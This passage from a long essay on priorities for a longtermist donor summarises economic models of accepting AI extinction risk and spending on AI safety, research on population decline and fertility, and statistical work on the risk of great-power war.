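In Jones's model, if AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10, so society should keep using the AI until v reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows to 55 times its starting level and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, and society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures to show how sensitive the answer is.

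In Jones's other model, society faces the risk once, when it adopts the AI. The highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

where U is the total discounted welfare that each choice leads to. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and 200-year lives |
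|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a slightly larger gamble than 10% growth does, because the benefit from consumption has a limit. Longer lives justify a much larger gamble, because extinction takes away years of life and medical progress that adds years can make up for that loss directly.

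Jones also tries giving more weight to the future. With γ at 2, if AI makes consumption infinite but doesn't lengthen lives, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, as a longtermist would expect. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling lifespans doubles the population, and the acceptable risk is 50%.

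These numbers compare using AI now with never using it. If safety research could make the same AI much less dangerous in 50 years, waiting would delay the gains in lifespan by 50 years, while extinction would rule them out forever. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until further research can no longer lower the risk. Such a delay would be a small loss to a donor who cares about the next 10,000 years.

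In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that society will develop AI and looks for the best level of spending on safety. If s is the share of income spent,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, δ is the extinction risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the best share is about 1.8% of GDP.

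In the full model, the baseline is a 1% risk over ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even counting only people now alive. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it.

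Actual spending seems to be far below these levels. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of world output. They consider this a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulations and safety measures that people adopt for other reasons. But even if the true figure were 1,000 times higher, it would be only about 0.1% of world output. This is a problem for the argument that growth makes us safer, which relies on governments choosing roughly the right amount of safety.

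### When growth and safety conflict

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risks that come from inventing new technologies rather than from having them. Suppose humanity will carry out a fixed series of dangerous experiments, each with the same chance of disaster. Doing them sooner doesn't change the total risk, but stopping before the last ones does. If it's more dangerous to do several at once, faster progress raises the total. Before allowing for any change in safety policy, their results look like this:

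| Source of the risk | Effect of faster growth on total risk |
|---|---|
| Existing technologies, until later ones make the world safe | Lowers it |
| Existing technologies, with no safe level ever reached | None, because catastrophe is certain anyway |
| Each new invention, equally dangerous at any speed | None |
| New inventions, more dangerous when rushed | Raises it |
| Technologies that advance faster while safety work keeps its old pace | Can raise it, even to certain catastrophe |

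Good policy can strengthen the case for faster growth. For example, testing wastewater for new diseases guards against the risks of every biology experiment under way, so it costs less per experiment when many happen at once. Protective equipment doesn't have this advantage, because every laboratory needs its own.

Faster growth looks worse when countries are rivals. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that a lack of coordination could stop richer societies from reducing the risk. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, argued that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people are. A country that thinks its rival will build a weapon first may feel unable to spend its new wealth on safety. This seems to me the most serious objection, since the countries most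 able to build dangerous technologies are often rivals.

The same problem could arise between companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build AI as capable as humans. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes such AI arrive sooner, but it raises the risk of disaster on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other.

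Our donor doesn't have to treat all growth alike, however. *Existential Risk and Growth* is about speeding up every technology together, and it accepts that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the overall pace of research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a similar point about AI. If transformative AI could arrive soon, several years of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

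Slowing AI doesn't automatically make it safer either. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a slowdown by itself adds months of exposure to existing models and leaves the danger of each new advance unchanged. A slowdown helps if developers use the time for safety research that works. Gan models a company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along its original path, with a monthly limit on risk and a delay of at most a year.

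Gan uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The slower plan lowers that chance to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to stay within both limits. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. But if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan's central assumption, no plan can stay within both limits, and nobody has yet measured how productive it is.

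## Population decline: projections and models

Growth depends on how many people are looking for new ideas, and that number may soon fall. In *After the Spike* (2025) and *Depopulation and Longtermism*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that longtermists have neglected this.

### How only 30 billion births could remain

In *With a Whimper*, an early version of the chapter, Geruso and Spears (2023) ask what would happen if the whole world settled at the 2020 US fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman. Already, 38% of people live in countries at or below that rate, so the assumption isn't extreme. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and fewer than 30 billion more would ever be born, rather than the trillions longtermists usually picture. Births would fall from about 140 million a year to 20 million by around 2350.

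The total is so small because of how a shrinking series adds up. Replacement fertility is about 2.1 rather than 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born, and some girls die before they can have children. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is 1.66 / 2.1, or about 0.8, times the size of the one before. If one generation has B births, then that generation and all later ones together have

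B + 0.8B + 0.8<sup>2</sup>B + 0.8<sup>3</sup>B + … = B / (1 − 0.8) = 5B

However many generations follow, they never add up to more than five times the first. Suppose there are 130 million births a year until 2100, or about ten billion in all, and 110 million a year in the generation after that. Over 30 years that generation has 3.3 billion births, so the series gives 16.5 billion births after 2100 and a total of about 26 billion. Eight generations later there are only about 18 million births a year. Geruso and Spears use a more detailed model that tracks people by age, but it gives much the same answer. They also try other fertility rates:

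| Children per woman | Example | Share of all human births still to come | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 23% | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 18% | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 15% | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 14% | 2240 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 14% | 2235 | 2270 |

Geruso and Spears worry that humanity would become small enough for some disaster to finish it off, though they don't expect the decline itself to continue down to the last couple. To show how small, they point out that the world last had 20 million births a year in the ninth century. That comparison is too alarming, because people in the ninth century died young. If people live to about 80, a world with 20 million births a year has around two billion people, more than were alive in 1900. At US fertility, the population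 would take roughly a thousand years to fall to ten million.

The 30 billion figure also requires low fertility to last forever. If births levelled off in 2350 and humanity survived another million years, there would be 20 trillion more births at 20 million a year, or 100 trillion at 100 million a year. For our donor, the level at which population settles could therefore matter more than the decline itself. Geruso and Spears suspect that population may never grow back after it declines, and that stabilising it may be the best people ever manage. In that case, stabilising early would be an enhancement in Ord's terms. But this requires that nobody in the next million years could raise the population again, which is hard to believe.

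### When the decline might begin

The UN's latest projection, from 2024, is that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100 (IISD, *Global Population to Peak This Century*). The UN now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier (ThePrint, *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*). The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) puts current world fertility at 2.24 births per woman and projects that it will drop below 2.1 around 2050.

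Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024) that world fertility had fallen to between 2.1 and 2.2 in 2023. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude that it is now likely below replacement. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, explains that they put both world fertility and the global replacement rate at about 2.2, the latter because more children die young in poor countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect population to peak at about nine billion around 2056.

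The two sides largely agree on how many children women are having now. They disagree partly about the replacement rate, and otherwise mostly about how quickly fertility will keep falling. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that his forecast matches the UN's low-fertility scenario. Recent data favour his forecast. Aris reports that 37 countries recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected. UN demographers expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but there were 230,000.

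Population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement. Yearly births peaked in about 2014, but the large generations born before then are still having children, and most of their parents are still alive. Demographers call this momentum. It also makes their forecasts unusually accurate over a few decades, because most of the people they are counting have already been born. In 1990 the UN projected 8.5 billion people for 2025 and was off by less than 4%. We can't infer from this record that forecasts for 2350 will be accurate, because everyone alive then will be descended from people who haven't been born yet.

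### Will fertility stay low?

The best evidence that fertility will stay low comes from counting how many children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. Among women born since 1950, this average has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with reliable records. Geruso and Spears found that it has never risen above 2 again in any of them. They also cite a statistical forecast with a 90% chance that world fertility will remain below replacement until 2300.

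Fertility will not necessarily settle at about two, because couples choose the size of their own family, not the population average. The abstract of *Terra Incognita*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), states that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". Weil (2024) makes a similar argument in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*.

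Still, zero out of 27 is weaker evidence than it looks. The countries share much of the same technology and culture, so they aren't 27 independent tests. The record also covers only a few decades, and Geruso and Spears use it to think about the next three centuries. In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf complains that they dismiss the idea that future generations might want different things without considering it. The overpopulation scare of the 1970s is another reason to be wary of long extrapolations about birth rates.

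Nobody is forecasting a large rebound in fertility soon. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) covers 44 populations with fertility below 1.5 children per woman. In its central forecasts, their fertility rises slightly on average by 2038, but none reaches 1.5, whereas nine do in the UN's projections.

Another possibility is that groups with large families will become the majority. In Astral Codex Ten's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, Scott Alexander notes that the Amish have about seven children per family and double every 20 years. If that continued, there would be about 450 million of them in the United States by 2250, slightly more than the rest of the population apart from Orthodox Jews. Alexander is half joking, but a growing group, however small, will eventually outnumber a shrinking one if both trends continue.

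Geruso and Spears reply that fertility in many high-fertility groups has fallen from six children per woman to about 2.5, and they expect it to keep falling. They also point out that children leave these groups. One study of countries with fewer than three children per woman found that differences in fertility between families raised the overall rate by only 4%, enough to move a rate of 1.66 to 1.73.

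Both replies seem right about the next few centuries but less convincing over 10,000 years. If a group of a million people has three children per woman and 80% of those children stay, 2.4 children per woman remain in the group. That is enough for the group to grow by about 14% per generation and reach a billion in roughly 1,550 years. If only 70% stay, it doesn't grow. The very long run therefore depends on whether any group can maintain its birth rate and retain its children for long enough, which nobody knows.

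Even on the US path, people would also have more than 300 years' warning before the population fell to two billion. Geruso and Spears answer that waiting could make recovery harder, because economies and expectations would adapt to small families. They compare the problem to climate change, where today's policies would be worse if scientists hadn't started measuring carbon dioxide decades before anyone knew what to do about it. This is a good argument for doing research now, but a weaker one for putting depopulation ahead of a danger that might arrive in ten years.

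### Fewer people, fewer ideas

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones uses the link between people and ideas to model how a shrinking population affects economic growth. In his model, living standards permanently stop rising if the population keeps shrinking.

The reason is that the yearly growth rates also form a shrinking series. Suppose each person produces the same proportional improvement in technology every year, whatever the current level of technology. If growth is 2% this year and the population falls by 1% a year, the growth rate also falls by 1% of itself each year, to 1.98%, then 1.96% and so on. These rates add up to 200%, so with continuous compounding, living standards level off at e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, times today's level.

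If ideas also get harder to find, the limit is lower. With φ at 0.5 in the equation from the last section, people end up only four times as rich:

| | Population constant | Population falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Income after 100 years | 4 times today's | 2.7 times today's |
| Income after 300 years | 16 times today's | 3.8 times today's |
| Eventual limit | None | 4 times today's |

Permanent stagnation is a problem for longtermists even at four times today's income, because in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model it makes catastrophe certain. Geruso and Spears add that people might also lose existing knowledge, since somebody has to maintain it.

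They also point out that a small population could support fewer specialists, and that some dangers cost the same to prevent however many people there are. Ten billion people might need to pay a 0.1% tax to deflect an asteroid. Even a 50% tax on ten million equally rich people would raise only half as much. But a population of ten million is a very long way off, and two billion people could raise the full sum with a 0.5% tax.

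The argument applies to asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, which happen whether or not anyone is doing research, but it doesn't clearly apply to engineered pathogens or dangerous AI. A world with fewer scientists would invent both cures and weapons more slowly. The same uncertainty made growth a risky bet for our donor.

Alexander doubts that population will make much difference to innovation this century. He notes that the world of 1820 to 1920 produced railways, electricity and aeroplanes with only 10% to 20% of today's population. In his rough model, if the number of researchers stayed the same, science would slow to 10% of its present speed over a century because the easy discoveries have gone. If the population also fell by 30%, science would slow to 7%. That comparison stops at 2100, but Jones's result is about what happens after that.

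Alexander mainly replies that AI will probably have transformed the world by 2100, writing that "2100 is not a real year." He also finds it odd to fear both a shortage of workers and mass unemployment caused by machines. In Jones's equation, it makes no difference whether a human or a computer does the research, so if AI can do it, the number of human researchers is no longer a limit.

Geruso and Spears don't rule this out, but they ask how anyone can be sure it will happen in time. Alexander puts the chance of avoiding both transformative AI and genetic engineering for intelligence before 2100 at 5% to 10%. Taken literally, that estimate reduces the value of work on population to 5% to 10% of what it would otherwise be. AI could also keep the economy growing without replacing the missing people. Whether it could replace them depends on whether AI systems can have lives worth living.

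### Hanson and cultural drift

In Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes noticing that a shrinking population would halt innovation, then asking why fertility was falling. He found about half a dozen cultural trends that reduced it and was puzzled that they all pushed in the same direction.

Hanson's explanation is that humanity has broken the process that once kept its customs healthy. Cultures evolve somewhat like species, in that customs spread when the people who hold them do well. He thinks this works when there are many separate cultures, bad customs have serious consequences, and neither the world nor the cultures change too quickly.

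In 1700 there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people. Most lived close to starvation. If a village adopted a harmful marriage custom, it was likely to die out or be absorbed by its neighbours. Then governments merged these villages into one or two hundred nations, often by force. Hanson argues that the world's elites have come to share a single culture in the last century. If that culture drifts towards customs that make people stop having children, few other cultures are left to replace it.

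In Hanson's account, cultural drift causes low fertility, which changes what a donor should fund. Baby bonuses would treat one symptom, while the same drift could be damaging other customs that nobody has thought to measure.

Hanson supports this mostly by analogy. Small, separate habitats such as coral reefs seem to have produced more than their share of surviving species, and industries with many small firms seem to innovate more than those dominated by a few. Neither is much evidence of how quickly human cultures go wrong. The Amish are also an awkward case for him, because if they outgrow everyone else, cultural selection still works, only slowly. Their growth might solve the population problem without restarting innovation, since they reject so much modern technology.

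Other explanations aren't well supported either. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered smartphones, housing costs and changing social norms, and favoured norms "more by elimination than by conviction". They then offered their own conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and makes it easy to have no children.

### Do smaller disasters leave a permanent mark?

Population models are also relevant to the case for preventing extinction, which relies partly on the idea that the survivors of a smaller disaster could rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that this assumes the survivors would have enough children for the population to recover.

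They compare disasters using what they call the long-term value ratio:

ratio = (share of present and future lives lost) / (share of present lives lost)

Extinction destroys 100% of both, so its ratio is 1. A disaster whose ratio is also 1 is just as good a target for a longtermist's money. To see why, suppose governments care only about people alive now and have divided their money sensibly between risks. The last $1 million they spend on each risk then saves the same number of present lives on average, because otherwise they would move money to where it saved more. A longtermist then only has to compare how long the damage lasts.

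In a *Summary thread* about the book's chapters, Alexandrie uses the example of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people. Suppose the last $1 million spent on either this risk or extinction saves 1,000 present lives on average. With eight billion people alive, this catastrophe would kill 800 million, so the money must cut its probability by 1.25 in a million. Extinction would kill ten times as many people, so the money must cut its probability by only a tenth as much.

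If a smaller catastrophe leaves the population 10% lower forever, preventing it saves a tenth as much of the future as preventing extinction. The same money prevents ten times as many of these catastrophes, so the two grants are equally good. If the population recovers and only 1% of all future lives are lost, the grant for preventing smaller catastrophes does a tenth as much good as the grant for preventing extinction. If the population ends up 15% smaller, it does 1.5 times as much good. In this framework, preventing extinction is therefore the better use of money only if humanity at least partly recovers from smaller disasters.

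Whether it would recover depends on why people have children, and Alexandrie and Eden look at three models:

| Model | What drives family size | After 10% of people die | After people, capital and natural resources all fall by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social determinants | Norms about the ideal family | Population stays 10% lower | Population stays 10% lower |
| Malthusian | Income, limited by natural resources | Population recovers fully | Population stays 10% lower |
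| Barro-Becker | Income, and the wages parents give up | Population partly recovers | Population stays 10% lower |

When people die but farms and factories survive, each survivor has more to work with, and wages rise. In the Malthusian model, richer people have more children until land again limits the population. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern fertility, higher wages let people afford more children but also increase the pay they lose by spending time raising them.

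With the numbers Alexandrie and Eden chose, the first effect is larger when a disaster kills less than about 13% of people, and the second is larger above that. The ratio is highest for a disaster that kills about 35%, where it reaches just under 2.4 according to an EA Forum summary with the same title as the chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*. That would mean a population more than 80% smaller in the long run. Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into the exact figures, and such a large decline does seem a lot to conclude from a wage effect.

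The models' result about wider destruction is more robust. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of its capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before. Wages wouldn't change, so in these models family size wouldn't either, and the population would stay half as large as it would have been without the war. This is a point in favour of working to prevent war, which destroys cities as well as killing people.

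I doubt that it puts war level with extinction, though. The ratio holds only if governments have already spread their money sensibly, and they seem to spend very little on preventing extinction. If the last $1 million spent on extinction risk saves ten times as many present lives as the last $1 million spent on smaller disasters, preventing extinction is ten times better even if nobody ever recovers from the smaller disasters. The forum summary adds that money for pandemic preparedness lowers the risk of mild, terrible and extinction-level pandemics at once, so a donor can't really buy protection against one size of disaster.

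Alexandrie and Eden also describe a grant that seems to do more good than extinction prevention. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. In the Barro-Becker model, doing both makes the population permanently larger by one part in eight billion. If there are 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, each $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion more, over 1,000 times as many as Greaves and MacAskill estimated for biosecurity.

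Alexandrie and Eden don't take this number literally, and Geruso and Spears's series shows how much it depends on the assumed population trend. The bed-net calculation assumes that one extra child adds 125 trillion people to the future, but if each generation is 0.8 times the size of the last, that child adds only about five, including the child.

### Can anyone raise birth rates?

If our donor decides that population matters most, they still have to choose what to fund, and the record of government spending is discouraging. Singapore committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year. According to Aris, its fertility rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025. Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland each spend about twice as large a share of national income on family benefits as the United States. But in 2019 Sweden and Denmark had the same fertility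 rate as the United States, and Norway and Finland had lower ones.

Some policies to raise fertility seem to work at first. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, explain that such policies can have large effects on yearly birth figures without much changing how many children women have over their lives. A baby bonus might persuade a couple to have a child at 29 instead of 32. This adds a birth in the first year and removes one three years later, so the couple still has the same number of children.

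Geruso and Spears argue that governments that forced people to have children, or not to have them, did terrible harm without clearly changing the trend. A colleague in public health warned them that politicians could use arguments like theirs to justify coercion again. Their book, *After the Spike*, doesn't propose any policies, as Life & Letters (2025) notes in an interview with them.

A policy would need to have a very large effect on fertility to stop the decline. Raising fertility from 1.66 to 1.75 would increase the number of births after 2100 by about a quarter, but the population would still shrink towards zero. Geruso and Spears instead want basic research into why people are having fewer children and what might help those who want more. Few people are working on that, so a modest grant could make a large difference. But the grant would fund research into whether the problem can be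 solved, and our donor would have to compare it with projects that could start reducing a risk this year.

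## War between great powers: statistics and risk estimates

A war between great powers could kill a large share of humanity within hours, whereas depopulation would take centuries. Great powers are countries with global interests and the armed forces to defend them. Today the main ones are the United States, China and Russia, and many lists also include India.

### How a war could affect the far future

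The most obvious way a great power war could harm the far future is through direct destruction. World War II killed about 66 million people, or 3% of everyone alive. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a profile by Stephen Clare, points out that the world economy has since grown more than tenfold and there are now about 10,000 nuclear warheads. A nuclear war could kill billions, and the survivors might not recover before another disaster wiped them out.

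Rivalry between great powers can also do harm without a war. During the Cold War, the number of nuclear warheads in the world grew from 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Tension also makes countries less willing to cooperate on other dangers. In 2022, China broke off climate talks with the United States because of a dispute over Taiwan. A race to build advanced AI could also lead countries to neglect safety.

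Finally, a dictatorship could win the war and use modern surveillance to entrench itself across the world, which would be a lock-in. A war can also change the long-run trajectory for the better, as in World War II, when the defeat of fascism preceded a wave of new democracies. Because this effect can be good or bad, Clare puts more weight on the routes that are clearly harmful.

### Existential risk factors

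Most of these routes run through some other danger. Ord calls something that raises other existential risks, without having to be one itself, an existential risk factor. He explained how to measure one to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast:

Size of a risk factor = total existential risk as things stand − total existential risk without the factor

Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He thinks about a tenth of that risk would disappear if we could guarantee that there would be no great-power war or serious threat of one. Great-power war therefore accounts for a risk of about one in 60. He estimates the risk from all natural causes together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000. Yet Ord noticed that effective altruists tended to see someone working on asteroids as part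 of their community, but not someone easing tensions between China and America.

Risk factors overlap, so their effects can't be added together. Suppose there is a 2% risk of a catastrophe that needs both hostile governments and careless laboratories. Removing either the hostility or the carelessness would eliminate the whole 2%, and removing both would still eliminate only 2%.

The one-tenth figure is Ord's judgement rather than the result of a model. He also calls the idea of risk factors dangerous, because almost any good cause could be said to reduce one. People might then work on popular, general causes instead of the neglected, specific risks.

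### Has war become rarer?

The value of preventing a great-power war depends on how likely one is. Tse (2018), in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, credits the historian John Lewis Gaddis with naming the years since 1945 the Long Peace, and the psychologist Steven Pinker with popularizing the idea. Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence, including war, has declined over the centuries. Suggested reasons for the Long Peace include nuclear deterrence, democracy, trade and international institutions.

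The main statistical objection is that war deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few very large wars account for most of the deaths. If 90 out of 100 wars kill 10,000 people each, nine kill a million each and one kills 100 million, the average is about 1.1 million deaths per war. Someone who had seen every war except the largest would calculate an average of 100,000, underestimating the deaths per war by a factor of 11.

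A few very large wars account for most battle deaths. The standard dataset, from the Correlates of War project, lists 95 wars between states, with a median of 8,000 battle deaths and an average of 334,000. Leaving out World War II would cut the average by about half.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. They estimated that the true average size of a large conflict is roughly twice the average in the historical record, because the record is too short to contain enough of the very worst ones. Conflicts with at least five million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and those with at least ten million came 133 years apart. If such conflicts occur at random and the underlying risk stays constant, the chance of going 70 years without one that kills at least ten million people is about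 59%.

They also object to the way Pinker adjusts old wars for population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people when the world had about 240 million. Scaled up to the population of 2015, that becomes 390 million deaths, compared with about 230 million for World War II scaled the same way. The adjustment makes the past look bloodier, and the original 13 million could be ten times too high. Still, Pinker's measure is the natural one for judging how likely a person was to die in a war. The share of humanity a war kills also matters to a donor worried about extinction.

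Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data neither support nor refute a real change. A later version of their work, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), makes the stronger claim that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing. The data can't establish this because the waiting times between wars are so long.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar result in 2018 using only the 95 wars between states, which began between 1823 and 2003. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, defines a large war as one in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths:

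| Period | Large wars begun | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset tested whether the drop in large wars after 1940 could be due to chance by simulating many histories in which the underlying danger never changed. Each simulation kept the date of every war but gave each one a size drawn at random from the real list. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940, and 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939. If the underlying danger is constant, the chance of a war as deadly as World War II is 43% per century.

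University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes Clauset's estimate that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Even if there had been no large wars after 2003, reaching significance would have taken only a few decades less. So the test could easily miss a real improvement. Clauset accepts this and claims only that any change can't have been dramatic.

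The 62% also counts quiet periods starting at any point in the 181 years, whereas people who credit nuclear weapons for the peace predict one starting at a particular time. With 24 large wars in 181 years, a rough calculation gives about a 15% chance of five or fewer in a particular 64-year period. This lower probability is more suggestive of a real change, though still far from proof.

In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked at how often countries fight as well as how many people die. He counted clashes in which both sides used force, relative to the number of pairs of countries that could plausibly fight each other. The typical rate was higher during the Cold War than in any other period since 1800 apart from the world wars. It fell after the Cold War, but only to about the level of the late nineteenth century. He found no sign that wars had become less deadly.

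Clauset and Braumoeller relied on the Correlates of War data, which may hide a decline in war. Before 1920, the project counted a country as a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with Britain and France. Its list for 1816 therefore has 23 states, nearly all of them European, at the start of an unusually peaceful period in Europe. Comparing these states with the whole world after 1945 could make the past look safer than it was.

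Newer methods haven't settled the matter. *Pi-Change* (2026) finds support for a decline in the deadliness of large conflicts over the past 80 years, but its method assumes from the start that the world wars are likely turning points. At Pinker's suggestion, *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) adds data on how often certain words appear in print. These data help only if word use changed when war did, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

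### The conflicts of 2025

Recent figures are discouraging. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, reports that deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians rose from 14,200 to 76,500 in a year, mainly because of Sudan.

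The threshold for the Uppsala count is only 25 battle deaths, so the eight conflicts range from border clashes to the war in Ukraine. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, includes the fighting between Thailand and Cambodia and between India and Pakistan, both of which have nuclear weapons. None of the eight was a direct war between two great powers.

The war in Ukraine easily passes Clauset's threshold for a large war. But even at the slower rate of 1940 to 2003, we would expect one or two large wars between 2004 and 2025. The new figures are better evidence that tensions have risen than that the Long Peace was an illusion.

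### Estimates for this century

Clare starts from the past 500 years, which had about two great-power wars per century. That rate gives a 2% chance of war each year and an 80% chance of at least one over 80 years. It also gives only a 20% chance of going 80 years without one, as has happened since World War II, so Clare allows for the possibility that the risk has fallen.

We can reproduce Clare's result by starting out 65% confident that the yearly risk is still 2% and 35% confident that it fell to 0.4% after 1945. The first view gives a 21% chance of 77 peaceful years, and the second gives 73%. Having seen those years, we should become about 65% confident in the lower risk. The chance of war over the next 77 years is 79% on the first view and 27% on the second. Weighting these by our new confidence gives 45%.

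| Event | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Great-power war by 2100 | 45% (Clare's calculation) |
| Great-power war before 2050 | About one in three (Clare's overall judgement) |
| World war with over ten million deaths before 2050 | 20% (Metaculus, a forecasting site, March 2023) |
| War between the United States and China before 2035 | 17% (aggregated forecast, June 2023) |
| War that causes human extinction this century | 0.025% to 1% (Clare) |

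The calculation alone would give 22% by 2050. Clare goes higher partly because relations between the great powers have worsened.

The extinction estimate is the least reliable because it extends a curve to wars hundreds of times deadlier than any in the data. Braumoeller's model implies that any given war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, so 50 wars in a century would carry a risk of about 1.5%. On Clauset's curve, a war with eight billion battle deaths is about 26 times rarer than one the size of World War II. But if each tenfold increase in deaths beyond that size makes wars about 30 times rarer, instead of three or four, a war that deadly would be about 10,000 times rarer. We can't determine from past wars which rate is right.

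Clare considers 1.5% too high, since a conventional war would have to reach every isolated community and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before then. The lower figure of 0.025% is the sum of rough guesses for five routes, such as nuclear and biological weapons. *Can a war cause human extinction?*, an EA Forum post, disputes Clare's earlier estimate of about 1%. After adding wars that cause lasting damage without killing everyone, Clare puts the direct risk to the long-term future at between 0.05% and 2%. Ord's 1.7 percentage points are near the top of that range, but they include the indirect effects of rivalry, which Clare excludes.

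### Do longtermists neglect war?

In Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War*, the science writer John Horgan complains that MacAskill worries too much about AI and too little about militarism, which Horgan calls an "apex problem" because it makes other problems worse. The world spends over $2 trillion a year preparing for war, money that could go towards poverty, pandemics or climate change.

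Horgan's concept of an apex problem is very close to Ord's concept of a risk factor. Ord ranks great-power war far above all natural risks, and 80,000 Hours lists it among the most pressing problems. Horgan concedes that MacAskill addresses war between great powers, and quotes MacAskill's regret that people trying to improve the world now rarely discuss it. That leaves his complaint that longtermists pay little attention to smaller wars and to militarism in general. Longtermists could reply that smaller wars are less likely to affect the far future, though a small war can draw in great powers.

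Horgan also argues that militarism is neglected and tractable. It may be neglected by activists, but Clare estimates that about 13,000 people in the American government, think tanks and universities work on the most relevant issues. An older estimate by 80,000 Hours put the number working on existential risks from AI at about 400. Even if that number had grown tenfold, more than three times as many people would be working on war as on existential risks from AI.

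On tractability, Horgan points out that the leaders of Russia and Ukraine could agree to end their war at once. But outsiders have little power over that decision, and the war was still the world's deadliest in 2025.

### Can extra money change the odds?

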